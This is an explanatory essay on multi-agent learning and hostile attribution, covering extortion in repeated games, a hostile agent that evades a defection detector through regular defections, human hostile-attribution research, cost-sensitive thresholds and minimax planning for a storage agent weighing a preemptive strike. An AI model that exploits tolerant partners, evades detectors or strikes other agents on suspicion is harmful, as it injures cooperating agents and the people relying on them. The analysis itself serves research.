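The full experiment combined these steps because playing against varied fixed strategies gave each agent a reason to keep adapting. Early in training, the agents opened games by trying to extort their partners. They then cooperated more with other learners, but mostly defected against fixed strategies that didn't reward cooperation.

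The third step was less reliable with a standard learning method than with the researchers' own, which predicts how the game will continue and simulates 15 rounds ahead. With the standard method, pairs of extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into mutual defection. The standard method's extorters were also more successful against the frozen agent, scoring about 1.25 points a round, compared with 0.9 for the researchers' method. Players scored 1 point for mutual cooperation in this version of the game, so only the standard method's extorters scored more than they would have by mutual cooperation.

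### Do language models adapt to a change as well as people do?

The evidence on language models is limited and partly contradictory. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered models in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 classic strategies. They also had ten people and the best-performing model play against a partner that changed strategy partway through a game.

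The paper's introduction states that the models adapted worse than people, but its abstract states that they matched or surpassed people. The results table supports the abstract. The model took an average of 3.7 rounds to recover from the change, while people took 5.4. The paper's text also states that people cooperated more often than the model after the change, but the table shows a cooperation rate of 62% for people and 67% for the model.

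The scores also seem inconsistent. In the table, the model cooperated 81% of the time and averaged 4.25 points against a partner that never changed strategy. Under the game's rules, a player that cooperates that often can average at most 3.4 points a round, so the two figures can't describe the same rounds. With only ten people and this many inconsistencies, the experiment doesn't show who adapts better.

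Liu and colleagues found a more basic failure when they had two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a 2025 model, negotiate with each other 20 times with access to their earlier negotiations. For most combinations of instructions given to the two copies, scores barely changed between the first five negotiations and the last five. A model that doesn't learn from its history with a partner is unlikely to notice that the partner is learning, but the experiment did not test this directly, and newer models may do better.

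### When tolerance invites exploitation

If an agent treats every change as learning, a hostile opponent can pass off its attacks as experiments. The detector that raises an alarm at 5 defections in 10 rounds never catches B if B defects in the same 4 rounds out of every 10. B then averages 3.8 points a round and A averages 1.8, although both could have averaged 3. B resembles the "hypocrite" that Au and Nau described, which hides deliberate defections among accidental ones, but B defects more regularly.

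Adapting to the partner doesn't solve this, since the naive learners and the frozen in-context learner both adapted, and their adapting made extortion possible. A could instead check whether B defects less often over time. Many learners explore less as they gain experience, so a partner that still defects 40% of the time after hundreds of rounds is probably not just exploring. This isn't proof, though, because a learner in a changing environment may have good reason to keep exploring.

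An honest learner also learns to defect if the other agent is too tolerant. If A always cooperates, each of B's experiments with defection earns 5 points instead of 3, and B will conclude that defecting is better, without meaning any harm. A can prevent this by retaliating once. If A defects in the round after B's experiment, when B has gone back to cooperating, B gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. B ends up a point worse off, and A doesn't have to decide whether B was exploring or cheating.

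This works only if B connects its loss in the second round with its own defection in the first. A learner that judges each move only by its immediate payoff will still prefer 5 points to 3. If B plays tit-for-tat between experiments, it will answer A's retaliation with another defection, and the two will start taking turns defecting, as they would after an accidental defection.

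## How do people misread intent, and does the comparison hold for machines?

Psychologists call the tendency to readily see hostility in ambiguous acts hostile attribution bias. People with this bias are, on average, somewhat more aggressive than others. Some of its likely causes, such as a history of threats, could affect a machine too. But a machine can retaliate after an accident without forming any belief about intent, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of a similar cause.

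Much of the research goes back to an experiment in *Social cognition and children's aggressive behavior* (Dodge, 1980), which compared how aggressive and non-aggressive schoolboys reacted when another child provoked them. When the other child's intention was unclear, aggressive boys were more likely to assume it was hostile, which helped to explain why they responded differently.

### How researchers measure the bias

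In most studies, researchers describe an unpleasant event and ask people why it happened. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most common tests for adults. The test contains 15 short stories, five about deliberate acts, five about accidents and five that are ambiguous. In one story, the reader walks past a group of teenagers and hears them laugh.

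After each story, people rate how deliberate the act was, how angry they would feel and how much they blame the other person. They also write down why the person acted that way and what they themselves would do. Trained raters then score the written answers for hostility and aggression.

An ambiguous story has no correct answer, so a high score shows only that someone is more suspicious than other people. The other ten stories, which describe deliberate acts and accidents, help explain that suspicion. Suppose two people both see hostility in 60% of the ambiguous stories. The first sees it in 95% of the deliberate acts and 20% of the accidents, while the second sees it in 65% of the deliberate acts and 55% of the accidents. The first person can tell deliberate acts from accidents but assumes the worst when unsure, while the second can hardly tell them apart.

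The form of the question may also affect how often children attribute hostile intent. *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims* first asked young children an open question about why another child had, for example, ruined their drawing, and offered a choice between a hostile and a harmless explanation only if the answer was unclear. It coded 15% of responses as hostile. *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood*, a study in Brazil, asked four-year-olds a closed question about whether the character was mean, and classed just over two thirds of them as attributing hostile intent. Its authors suggest that the closed question may have raised the figure. The two groups of children also differed in other ways, so the wording may explain only part of the gap.

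### How strong is the link with aggression?

The link between children's aggression and their tendency to attribute hostile intent to others is real but modest. *Hostile attribution of intent and aggressive behavior* (Orobio de Castro, Veerman and colleagues, 2002) combined 41 studies of children and found an effect size of d = 0.35, where d is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited* (Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues, 2019) added 75 newer studies and found d = 0.33.

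If d is 0.33, a randomly chosen aggressive child will show more hostile attribution than a randomly chosen non-aggressive child about 59% of the time. With no link at all, the figure would be 50%. The average also hides large differences between studies:

| Studies included | Children | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29,272 | 0.33 |
| Stories that children read themselves | 6,363 | 0.44 |
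| Stories on video | 3,674 | 0.23 |
| Live interaction with another child | 57 | 1.33 |
| Aggressive children whom their peers also reject | 1,270 | 0.61 |
| Children referred to a clinic for aggression | 1,448 | 0.48 |

Verhoef and colleagues conclude that the link is stronger when a situation engages children's emotions. The results from live interactions support this, but they come from only two small studies. The other results fit less well, because the effect was smaller for videos than for written stories, though one might expect videos to be more engaging.

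The link between hostile attribution and aggression was about as strong when the provoking child was a stranger (0.29) as when it was an enemy (0.26). This suggests that aggressive children have a general tendency to assume hostility, rather than accurate memories of particular bullies, although only three studies involved enemies. Verhoef and colleagues had also expected a stronger link with reactive aggression, an angry response to a perceived threat or provocation, than with aggression in general, but the figures (0.36 and 0.33) were too close to count as different. This fits poorly with the theory that hostile attributions cause retaliation, though general measures of aggression also include some retaliation.

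### Children in twelve groups

Dodge, Malone and colleagues (2015), in *Hostile attributional bias and aggressive behavior in global context*, followed 1,299 children from 12 groups in nine countries for four years, starting when the children were about eight. In the third year, the children heard ten stories in which another child did something unpleasant to them, such as bumping them into a puddle while they were wearing new shoes. They said whether the other child had done it by accident or on purpose, then chose one of three responses.

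The children judged 38.5% of the acts deliberate. They chose an aggressive response 19.6% of the time after judging an act deliberate, compared with 3.7% after judging one accidental. Even when they believed that someone had harmed them on purpose, they chose a peaceful response about 80% of the time.

Dodge and colleagues describe this as a fivefold increase within the same child, but their statistical model gives a much smaller effect. The raw percentages correspond to an odds ratio of about 6.3, while the model, which accounts for differences between children, gives an estimate of 1.46. Part of the gap may arise because some children are both more suspicious and more aggressive than others, whatever they think of a particular act.

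The averages for four of the groups show how loosely attribution and aggression can be connected:

| Group | Acts judged deliberate | Aggressive responses chosen | Child's own rating of long-term aggression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zarqa, Jordan | 54% | 19% | 9.9 |
| Kisumu, Kenya | 38% | 28% | 7.1 |
| Manila, Philippines | 29% | 5% | 9.7 |
| Jinan, China | 17% | 3% | 4.4 |

Jordan and China fit the theory: values were high throughout in Jordan and low throughout in China. But children in Kenya chose aggressive responses most often although they were not especially suspicious. Children in the Philippines rated themselves as very aggressive although they were among the least suspicious. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that another mechanism may operate in the Philippines.

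Hostile attribution also predicted children's later ratings of their own aggression, after the researchers accounted for earlier aggression, but it did not predict their mothers' ratings in the same analysis. Children may therefore have described themselves consistently across questionnaires without behaving more aggressively. More aggressive children also became more likely to see hostility a year later. This may be because they provoke others into treating them badly, which gives them good evidence for their suspicion.

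### Does changing the attribution change the aggression?

None of these studies shows that hostile attributions cause aggression. If such attributions do cause it, teaching people to see harmless explanations more often should make them less aggressive. Researchers have tried this with cognitive bias modification, which trains people by repeatedly steering them towards a harmless reading of ambiguous situations.

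*The effects of cognitive bias modification on hostile interpretation bias* (2024) combined 16 randomised studies with 1,449 participants. The training reduced hostile interpretations moderately (d = −0.62) and aggression slightly (d = −0.28). But hostile interpretations fell significantly only on tests that resembled the training. Aggression fell significantly only when participants reported it themselves, perhaps because they had guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Other measures of aggression showed a small effect, which fell to zero without one unusually positive study.

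Another meta-analysis had concluded that such training does reduce aggression. van Dijk, AlMoghrabi and Leijten (2024), in *One research question, two meta-analyses, three conclusions*, trace the disagreement partly to differences in how the training was defined and how aggression was measured. They conclude that the training changes people's interpretations but does not work by itself as a treatment for aggression.

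These results don't settle whether attributions cause aggression. Training may have changed only how people answered similar questions, not their beliefs about real provocations. Dodge and colleagues point to more encouraging programmes. One, Fast Track, reduced hostile attribution in children with early behaviour problems, and this reduction statistically accounted for part of their lower delinquency as adolescents. But the researchers assigned children to a whole programme and didn't vary attribution alone, so anything else the programme changed might explain the lower delinquency.

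Clearer evidence comes from the repeated games of Rand and colleagues, in which adults cooperated more when they could see what their partners had intended. Information about intent can therefore change how people treat a partner, but this result doesn't show that aggressive people would become peaceful if they stopped being habitually suspicious.

### Is suspicion the starting point?

Dodge (2006), in *Translational science in action*, proposes that hostile attribution is universal in early life and that children learn to see harmless explanations as they grow up. On this view, the bias lasts in people who did not fully learn to do this.

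The Brazilian study fits this idea, because most of its four-year-olds attributed hostile intent and those who did were not more aggressive at six or seven. The 15% in the study of bullies fits it less well. The bias also doesn't always seem harmless in young children, since the dissertation *Everyone is Mean to Me* found a correlation of 0.20 between the bias and aggression, similar to that in older children.

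The dissertation also found no connection between hostile attribution and children's ability to understand other people's mental states. A child may understand that someone could have acted by accident and still think it unlikely.

Where hostility is common, suspicion may also be accurate. Suppose the storage agent A from the first section had previously worked where 40% of strangers were hostile. After one deletion, its correct posterior would have been 89%. If A keeps that 40% prior in a place where only 5% are hostile, it will still reach 89%, although the correct figure is 39%. Dodge and colleagues similarly suggest that some groups' habits of suspicion developed in response to real threats.

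### Which causes could arise in a machine?

Of the reasons people misread intent, a history of being threatened has the most direct counterpart in machines. A learning agent that trains mainly against attackers will expect attacks, and A's 40% prior is a simple version of this. An agent that trains mainly against harmless opponents can also fail to expect attacks, which may explain why Petran and Edelkamp's predictor, trained only on foragers, was little help against a pursuer.

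In people, the effect of haste may come from emotion. In *Hostile attributional biases among aggressive boys are exacerbated under conditions of threats*, Dodge and Somberg tested 65 boys aged eight to ten in relaxed and threatening conditions and found that threat increased aggressive boys' bias toward seeing hostile intent. Verhoef and colleagues suggest that strong emotions leave people less capacity for reflection, so they rely on their existing beliefs. A program can run out of computing time without having emotions. If it discards unlikely goals to save time, it may lose the harmless explanation, but it may equally lose the hostile one, so cutting its time doesn't always make it more likely to infer hostile intent.

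Missing context can mislead both people and machines. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) tested whether three language models, Llama3, Mistral and Gemma, were biased in attributing people's behaviour to personality or circumstances. Adding information about a social media message's context and goal to the instructions reduced this bias and helped the models classify messages more accurately. These are older models, and the experiment did not measure whether they interpreted accidents as hostile.

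Skewed training data could affect a machine much as a threatening history would, even if it has never met an attacker. The meta-analysis *Violent Media and Hostile Appraisals* found that people's exposure to violent media is associated with more hostile interpretations, including in experiments. Language models learn from text, and people probably write about deliberate sabotage more often than about mistyped commands. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2024) argues that harmful biases follow from the basic design of these models and that developers cannot avoid them without rethinking it. If that's right, a hostile slant learned from text would be hard to remove completely. But this is a position paper about bias in general, and later training may counteract or even reverse the slant.

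Other causes are part of human development. The Brazilian study found that children were more likely to attribute hostile intent if their mothers did. Rejection by other children and harsh parenting may also contribute. A machine has no childhood, but one that learns from another model's output could pick up that model's tendency to attribute hostile intent.

Evolution may also have made people quick to suspect an agent behind an event, if overlooking an attacker was usually more harmful than suspecting a harmless noise. Machines did not inherit this tendency, but developers can create it by penalising misses more than false alarms. Detecting an agent is a different step from judging its intent. When A's log wrongly lists B as the source of a deletion made by the nightly clean-up, A has the wrong culprit before it considers motive.

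### Telling mechanisms apart

We can learn little about why an agent retaliated from the retaliation alone. Each of the following storage agents retaliates after a single accidental deletion, although an agent with accurate estimates and a 50% decision threshold would not.

| Agent | Belief that B is hostile before the deletion | Belief afterwards | When it retaliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects many hostile strangers | 20% | 75% | Above 50% |
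| Underestimates accidents | 5% | 76% | Above 50% |
| Acts on weak suspicion | 5% | 39% | Above 30% |
| Plays tit-for-tat | None | None | After any deletion |

The first two agents have something like hostile attribution bias, for different reasons. The third has accurate beliefs, and the fourth has no beliefs about intent. A questionnaire only about intent after the event can't distinguish the first two, but an experimenter could distinguish them by telling both that benign strangers cause accidents in 5% of interactions. The second agent's belief would drop to 39% and it would stop retaliating. The first agent wouldn't change, because it already assumes 5%.

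With a language model, researchers would also have to check that the belief it states is the one that guides its actions. A model might choose to retaliate and then attribute a hostile motive to the other agent as a justification. Researchers could look for an internal signal that tracks how hostile the model takes the other agent to be, change only that signal, and see whether the model still retaliates. This test works only if the signal represents what the researchers think it does, as with the poker program that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

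Lyu and colleagues trained two language models on human ratings of questionnaire answers, and the models then rated new answers much as people had. This match doesn't show that the models make hostile attributions themselves, because the task only required them to recognise such attributions in people's writing.

Human bias also has several parts. In *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases*, people who paid more attention to angry faces behaved more aggressively but did not describe themselves as more aggressive, whereas people who interpreted ambiguous situations as hostile did. If a machine shared the human mechanism, noticing threats and interpreting acts should be similarly separate in it.

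The most direct way to test whether a threatening history causes agents to misread accidents as hostile would be to train copies of one model on material that differs only in how often other agents are hostile, then give them ambiguous accidents in unfamiliar tasks. If the copies with more hostile training interpreted the accidents as hostile more often, the training must have caused the difference. Researchers can't assign children to threatening childhoods, so they could get better evidence on this point about machines than about people.

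## How sure should an agent be before it acts against another?

An agent should act against another once the probability that the other is hostile passes a threshold, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The threshold is often below one half, because overlooking a hostile agent can do more harm than acting against a harmless one.

Let p be the probability of hostility, $C_{FA}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p and pays $C_{FA}$. If it does nothing, it is wrong with probability p and pays $C_M$. Acting has the lower expected cost when

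$$(1-p)\,C_{FA} < p\,C_M, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_M}$$

With equal costs the threshold is 50%. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, it is 10%.

### The first-strike game

Suppose A and B must each choose, at the same moment, whether to wait or to strike. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | −10, 2 |
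| A strikes | 2, −10 | −6, −6 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. Here, by contrast, waiting is the best reply to an agent that waits, so the only reason to strike is the fear that the other agent will, which makes the strike preemptive.

Treat a hostile agent as one that strikes and a benign agent as one that waits. Against a benign B, A gets 4 by waiting and 2 by striking, so a false alarm costs 2. Against a hostile B, A gets −10 by waiting and −6 by striking, so a miss costs 4. The threshold is 2/(2 + 4), or one third. (A minimax agent, which looks only at the worst outcome of each choice, would strike at any probability.)

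A miss adds only 4 to A's loss, because A loses 10 when a hostile B strikes first but would lose 6 even if A struck. If A counted the full 10, its threshold would be 17% instead of 33%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns that people easily make this mistake of measuring costs from different starting points, and finds it in the costs supplied with a well-known set of loan data.

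Now apply these payoffs to the deleted file.

| What A has seen | Probability that B is hostile | Expected payoff from waiting | Expected payoff from striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| One deletion | 39% | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| One deletion, then a harmless interaction | 21% | 1.1 | 0.3 |

A should wait before the deletion, strike after it, and wait again after one harmless interaction. With the mistaken threshold of 17%, A would still strike at 21%.

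### Waiting, restricting and asking

If A can watch one more interaction before deciding, there is a 74% chance that the interaction will be harmless and A will no longer want to strike. If B deletes another file instead, A's estimate rises to 88% and it strikes on much stronger evidence. The extra observation improves A's expected payoff from −1.10 to −0.55.

Delay is risky if B might strike while A is still watching. With these numbers, waiting for one more interaction is worthwhile unless a hostile B has more than about a 59% chance of striking in the meantime. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* describes a similar problem for an impala that hears a noise behind a bush. It could investigate if it had time, but doing so could be fatal if the noise came from a lion.

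A may also have a milder option than a strike. Suppose it can send everything B deletes to a recycle bin, which gives A 3.5 if B is benign and −7 if B is hostile. Compared with waiting, this lowers A's payoff by 0.5 if B is benign and raises it by 3 if B is hostile, so it is worthwhile when the probability that B is hostile exceeds 0.5/(0.5 + 3), or 14%. Compared with the recycle bin, a strike lowers A's payoff by another 1.5 if B is benign and raises it by only 1 more if B is hostile, so A should strike only if that probability exceeds 60%.

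After one deletion, when A's estimate is 39%, it should therefore use the recycle bin, although it should strike if its only choices were to wait or strike. A can also restore B's full access after two harmless interactions, when its estimate falls to 10%. This works because A can still see what B tries to delete, which a complete block would prevent.

Asking B what happened is even easier, but it helps only if hostile and benign agents tend to answer differently. Suppose a benign B gives a convincing explanation 90% of the time and a hostile B does so 60% of the time. A convincing explanation then lowers A's estimate of the probability that B is hostile from 39% to 30%, just below the threshold for a strike.

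### Sensitivity and criterion

Much evidence about an agent's intent comes in degrees, like the intensity of a scowl, unlike a deletion, which either happens or doesn't. Signal detection theory treats such graded evidence as a noisy reading on a scale, where readings from benign and hostile agents form two overlapping bell curves.

Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, stress that signal detection theory separates two reasons why observers differ. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion is the reading above which the observer responds. Lowering the criterion catches more hostile agents but causes more false alarms. To reduce both misses and false alarms, the observer needs greater sensitivity, which means better information.

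The best criterion depends on how common hostility is as well as on the costs. An observer should act when the evidence ratio is high enough:

$$\frac{P(O \mid \text{hostile})}{P(O \mid \text{benign})} > \frac{P(\text{benign})}{P(\text{hostile})} \times \frac{C_{FA}}{C_M}$$

This is the same rule as before, written in terms of the evidence. If 5% of agents are hostile and the payoffs are those of the first-strike game, the right-hand side is 19 × 0.5, or 9.5. One deletion has an evidence ratio of 12, which is only just enough.

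The next table applies the rule to 10,000 strangers, of whom 500 are hostile. The neutral criterion lies halfway between the two curves. The total penalty is 2 points for each false alarm plus 4 for each miss.

| Observer | Hostile agents caught | Benign agents struck | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never strikes | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| d′ = 2, neutral criterion | 421 | 1,507 | 3,330 |
| d′ = 2, best criterion | 225 | 159 | 1,420 |
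| d′ = 3, best criterion | 387 | 116 | 690 |

With the neutral criterion, the observer acts against 84% of hostile agents but still does worse than an observer that never acts. With the best criterion, it doesn't act against more than half of the hostile agents.

People seem to adjust their criterion too little. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which participants had to tell a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for correctly identifying the high tone. The best criterion was 0.4 standard deviations from neutral, in favour of answering "high". Participants without symptoms of anxiety or low mood moved theirs by only 0.13 on average, and those with symptoms moved theirs by 0.05 in the wrong direction. Both groups could tell the tones apart about equally well.

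### Smoke detectors and lions

People put up with smoke detectors that go off when someone makes toast because missing a fire can be fatal. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this to explain why the body's defences, such as pain, coughing and panic, so often respond when nothing is wrong. In his example, fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories, and a lion's attack does as much harm as losing 10,000. If fleeing gives complete protection, the animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%.

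Nesse's threshold, the calories spent fleeing divided by the calories lost in an attack, is equivalent to the formula above. The animal spends 100 calories on fleeing even when the lion is real, so it loses 9,900 more by staying than by fleeing, and 100/(100 + 9,900) is again 1%. Nesse writes that 99% of responses will then be false alarms. That is true of noises that only just justify fleeing, but the overall share will be lower if the animal sometimes hears clearer signs of a lion.

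The smoke-detector principle justifies fleeing much better than it justifies striking. When an animal flees from a harmless noise, only that animal loses anything. In the first-strike game, a false alarm makes A lose 2 points and a benign B lose 14, from 4 to −10. If A weighed B's loss equally with its own, the total loss from a false alarm would be 16, and the threshold for striking would rise from 33% to 80%.

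### Cautious choices and distorted beliefs

Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, apply similar reasoning to how people read intentions. They argue that if one kind of error was consistently more harmful during human evolution, natural selection will have produced a bias towards the other kind, even if this makes people err more often overall. They propose, for example, that men overestimate women's sexual interest because missing an opportunity reduced the number of children their male ancestors had by more than a rejection did. They expect women to underestimate men's commitment, because being abandoned with a child was worse than making a sincere man prove himself.

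In their first study, 217 students answered questions about men's and women's intentions. On a seven-point scale of reluctance to commit, women rated men at 4.5, while men rated other men at 4.0. Men also saw more sexual interest than women did in behaviour such as smiling at a party. But they did so whether a man or a woman was smiling, so this result doesn't show a bias specific to women's intentions. The study also didn't directly measure anyone's true intentions.

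The theory's weak point is the step from unequal harms to distorted beliefs. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that when one error is more harmful than another, this justifies a cautious threshold for acting, not a distorted belief. Suppose you hear something approaching in the dark. It is sensible to get out of the way early, but you can do that while estimating its arrival time correctly. Always estimating too early has no advantage over estimating accurately and leaving a margin. McKay and Efferson accept that a distorted belief could be useful if something prevented accurate ones, for instance if the brain circuits for them required too many resources. The theory then has to explain what that obstacle was.

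Much cautious behaviour can arise without a distorted belief. If a miss is z times as bad as a false alarm, an agent that reliably picks the better option will act once it puts the probability of a threat above 1/(1 + z). This threshold falls fastest when z is small. Raising z from 1 to 2 lowers it from 50% to 33%, while raising z from 10 to 20 lowers it only from 9% to 5%.

*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) reports an experiment with 670 people, designed to separate cautious choices from distorted beliefs. Participants guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. Red had a probability of one third, and each participant first received a private hint that was right 60% of the time. In some sessions both errors cost the same, and in others wrongly guessing blue cost 12 Swiss francs and wrongly guessing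 red cost 6. Some participants also read that the experimenters would "punish" or "reward" them if the state was red, wording meant to make them suspect an unseen agent behind the outcome.

The unequal costs made people guess red much more often. Someone with accurate beliefs would do the same, because a red hint raises the probability of red to 43%, which is above the threshold for guessing red when costs are unequal (33%) but below the threshold when they are equal (50%). The wording about punishment had no detectable effect. This doesn't rule out an evolved tendency to suspect hidden agents, since a few words on a screen may be too weak to trigger it.

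### When belief and threshold are fused

In a learned system, it may be impossible to separate the belief that another agent is hostile from the threshold for acting on that belief. If training rewards only the results of actions, the system earns the same reward whether it attacks because its threshold is low or because it overestimates hostility.

Elkan describes a common training practice that can produce the overestimate. Standard learning methods optimize for accuracy, which amounts to a 50% threshold. Developers who want a different threshold often change the mix of training examples instead. According to Elkan's formula, a developer who wants A to act at one third should halve the benign examples. A system that learned perfectly from the altered data would strike when it should, but it would double the odds of hostility in every case. After one deletion, it would put the probability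 of hostility at 56% instead of 39%.

The error becomes harmful when someone else relies on that belief. Suppose another developer doesn't know how A was trained and adds a cautious threshold of one third. A now counts the harm of a miss twice and strikes whenever the true probability is above 20%. After a deletion and one harmless interaction, the true probability is 21%, so A strikes when it should wait.

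A fused system also adapts badly when the stakes change. If A gets good backups and the loss from a miss falls from 4 to 1, the right threshold rises to 67%. An agent that keeps its belief and threshold separate can use the new threshold immediately, but a fused one will keep striking at 39% until someone retrains it.

Elkan recommends training on the data as they are, then calculating each decision from the estimated probability and the costs. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a user guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, also sets the threshold after training and warns that the default of 50% is probably not the best. Elkan's calculation needs reasonably accurate probabilities, but naive Bayesian classifiers, a common type of system, usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. They still tend to rank cases correctly, so Elkan suggests finding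 their best threshold by trial on data instead of calculating it from the costs.

### When hostile agents are rare

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if hostility is rare enough. Suppose a detector catches 99% of hostile agents and flags 1% of benign ones. The table shows its results for 100,000 agents.

| Share of agents that are hostile | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that a flagged agent is hostile |
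|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,950 | 950 | 84% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

With a threshold of one third, an alarm alone justifies a strike only if at least about one agent in 200 is hostile. If fewer are hostile, A should respond to the alarm by looking more closely.

McKay and Efferson describe an airport guard who searches everyone wearing a certain kind of clothing, because 99% of terrorists wear it and only 20% of peaceful people do. These figures are invented. Even if one person in ten were a terrorist, which is a wild overestimate, someone dressed that way would still more likely be peaceful. A guard who wanted only to make as few mistakes as possible would therefore search nobody, and would never catch a terrorist. Whether a search is worthwhile depends on how much less harm it does than an attack.

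False alarms can also spread when agents watch one another. *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups* models groups whose members face two kinds of error, one worse than the other. It finds that individuals in large groups should avoid a strong initial bias towards one response, because otherwise a few mistaken responses would often lead the rest of the group to copy them.

An agent trained where hostility was common may also overestimate it where it is rare. Elkan shows how to correct for this without retraining, provided that the proportion of hostile agents has changed but the behavior of each kind has not. Suppose A learned from data in which half the agents were hostile, and it now works where 5% are. If A judges a stranger 90% likely to be hostile, the odds are 9 to 1. A multiplies these by the new prior odds, 1 to 19, and gets 9 to 19. The corrected probability is 32%, so under the first-strike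 payoffs A should wait.

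## Does planning for the worst case make agents strike first?

An agent that plans for the worst case will strike first if doing so would leave it best off in the event of an attack. If it has a safer option, such as moving its files out of reach, the same reasoning makes it do that instead. It can make either choice without believing that anyone is hostile.

### Why designers assume the worst

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a competent opponent tries to make things as bad as possible for the agent. Assuming the worst is then an accurate opponent model. If the opponent is weaker than assumed, the agent does at least as well as it planned.

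Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), turned this idea into a learning method, minimax-Q. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each situation and picks the best. Minimax-Q keeps a separate estimate, Q(s, a, o), for every combination of a situation s, the agent's action a and the opponent's action o. The value of a situation is the average reward that the agent can guarantee there, whatever the opponent does:

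$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{o} \sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(s, a, o)$$

Here π(a) is the probability with which the agent chooses action a. It may need to choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors, because a good opponent can counter any predictable choice. After the agent receives a reward r and reaches a new situation s′, it updates its estimate:

$$Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,]$$

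The learning rate α determines how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ determines how much future rewards count. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the estimates converge on the correct values if the agent keeps trying every combination and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

Littman tested the method on a simple version of soccer, with two players on a 4-by-5 grid. He trained players with each method, either against a player that moved at random or against another learner of the same kind. He then stopped each player from learning further and trained a challenger to beat it.

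| Learning method and training opponent | Games won against a random player | Share won against a hand-written program | Share won against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random player | About 6,450 | 48% | 35% |
| Minimax-Q, another learner | About 7,150 | 54% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, random player | About 11,230 | 26% | 0% |
| Q-learning, another learner | About 8,560 | 76% | 0% |

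All four players won over 99% of their completed games against the random player, but the Q-learners won more games in the same number of moves. Caution therefore led the minimax players to win fewer games against a weak opponent. It also protected them, since neither Q-learner won any games against its challenger. A fully trained minimax player should have broken even with its challenger, so Littman concluded that training had stopped too early.

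Littman acknowledged that studying only zero-sum games made it impossible to consider cooperation. In other games, the action that is worst for A may also be bad for the other agent, which then has no reason to choose it.

### Friend or foe

*Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) introduced a method for games in which players' interests can overlap. According to *Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the method requires every other agent to be labelled "friend" or "foe" in advance. The learner then assumes that its friends work together to maximise its value and that its foes work together to minimise it.

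In the first-strike game, if B's label is "friend", A expects the best outcome, 4, and waits. If the label is "foe", A expects −10 from waiting and −6 from striking, so it strikes.

The method therefore leaves the hardest question, whether B is hostile, to whoever assigns the label. It also cannot represent a 39% probability that B is hostile. A designer who labels B "foe" only when hostility is the more likely explanation uses a threshold of 50%, but the correct threshold for these payoffs is one third. Treating all foes as a single team could also misattribute intent, because A would plan as if two agents that have never met were conspiring against it.

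### Worst-case planning in the first-strike game

A maximin agent compares only the worst outcomes, −10 for waiting and −6 for striking, so it always strikes. Choosing at random doesn't improve its guarantee, because any chance of waiting makes its expected result worse if B strikes. It would strike every stranger even if only one in a million were hostile.

Maximin also leaves out B's payoffs, even though B would lose 2 points by striking while A waits. In a zero-sum game, A loses nothing by planning for its guaranteed minimum against a perfect opponent, because that opponent would never let it get more. This game is not zero-sum, and A gives up an outcome in which both agents get 4 to guarantee itself at least −6.

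Minimax-Q can reach this result after a single accident. Suppose A uses it to play the first-strike game repeatedly and considers only the current round. In Littman's version, every estimate starts at 1. While B only waits, A learns the payoffs of 4 and 2, but its estimates for B's strikes remain at 1, so both of A's choices have the same worst case. If B then strikes by mistake while A is waiting, A's estimate for that combination falls towards −10, and A prefers to strike from then on. Later peaceful rounds don't change this, because they update only the estimates for B waiting. Minimax-Q estimates the payoff of each combination but doesn't track how often B chooses each action.

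Whether A strikes depends on how well a strike protects it from an attack. If striking improved A's payoff against a hostile B only from −10 to −9.9, an expected-value agent would strike only when the probability of hostility exceeded 95%, while a maximin agent would always strike. But if striking a hostile B gave A −11, the maximin agent would always wait. A small change in one payoff can reverse the maximin agent's choice, even if the outcome with that payoff almost never happens.

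Giving A other options can also change the result. The table adds the recycle bin from the earlier example and the option of moving A's files to a separate disk, which ends the cooperation but puts the files out of B's reach.

| A's choice | Payoff if B is benign | Payoff if B is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | −10 |
| Recycle bin | 3.5 | −7 |
| Strike | 2 | −6 |
| Move the files | 0 | 0 |

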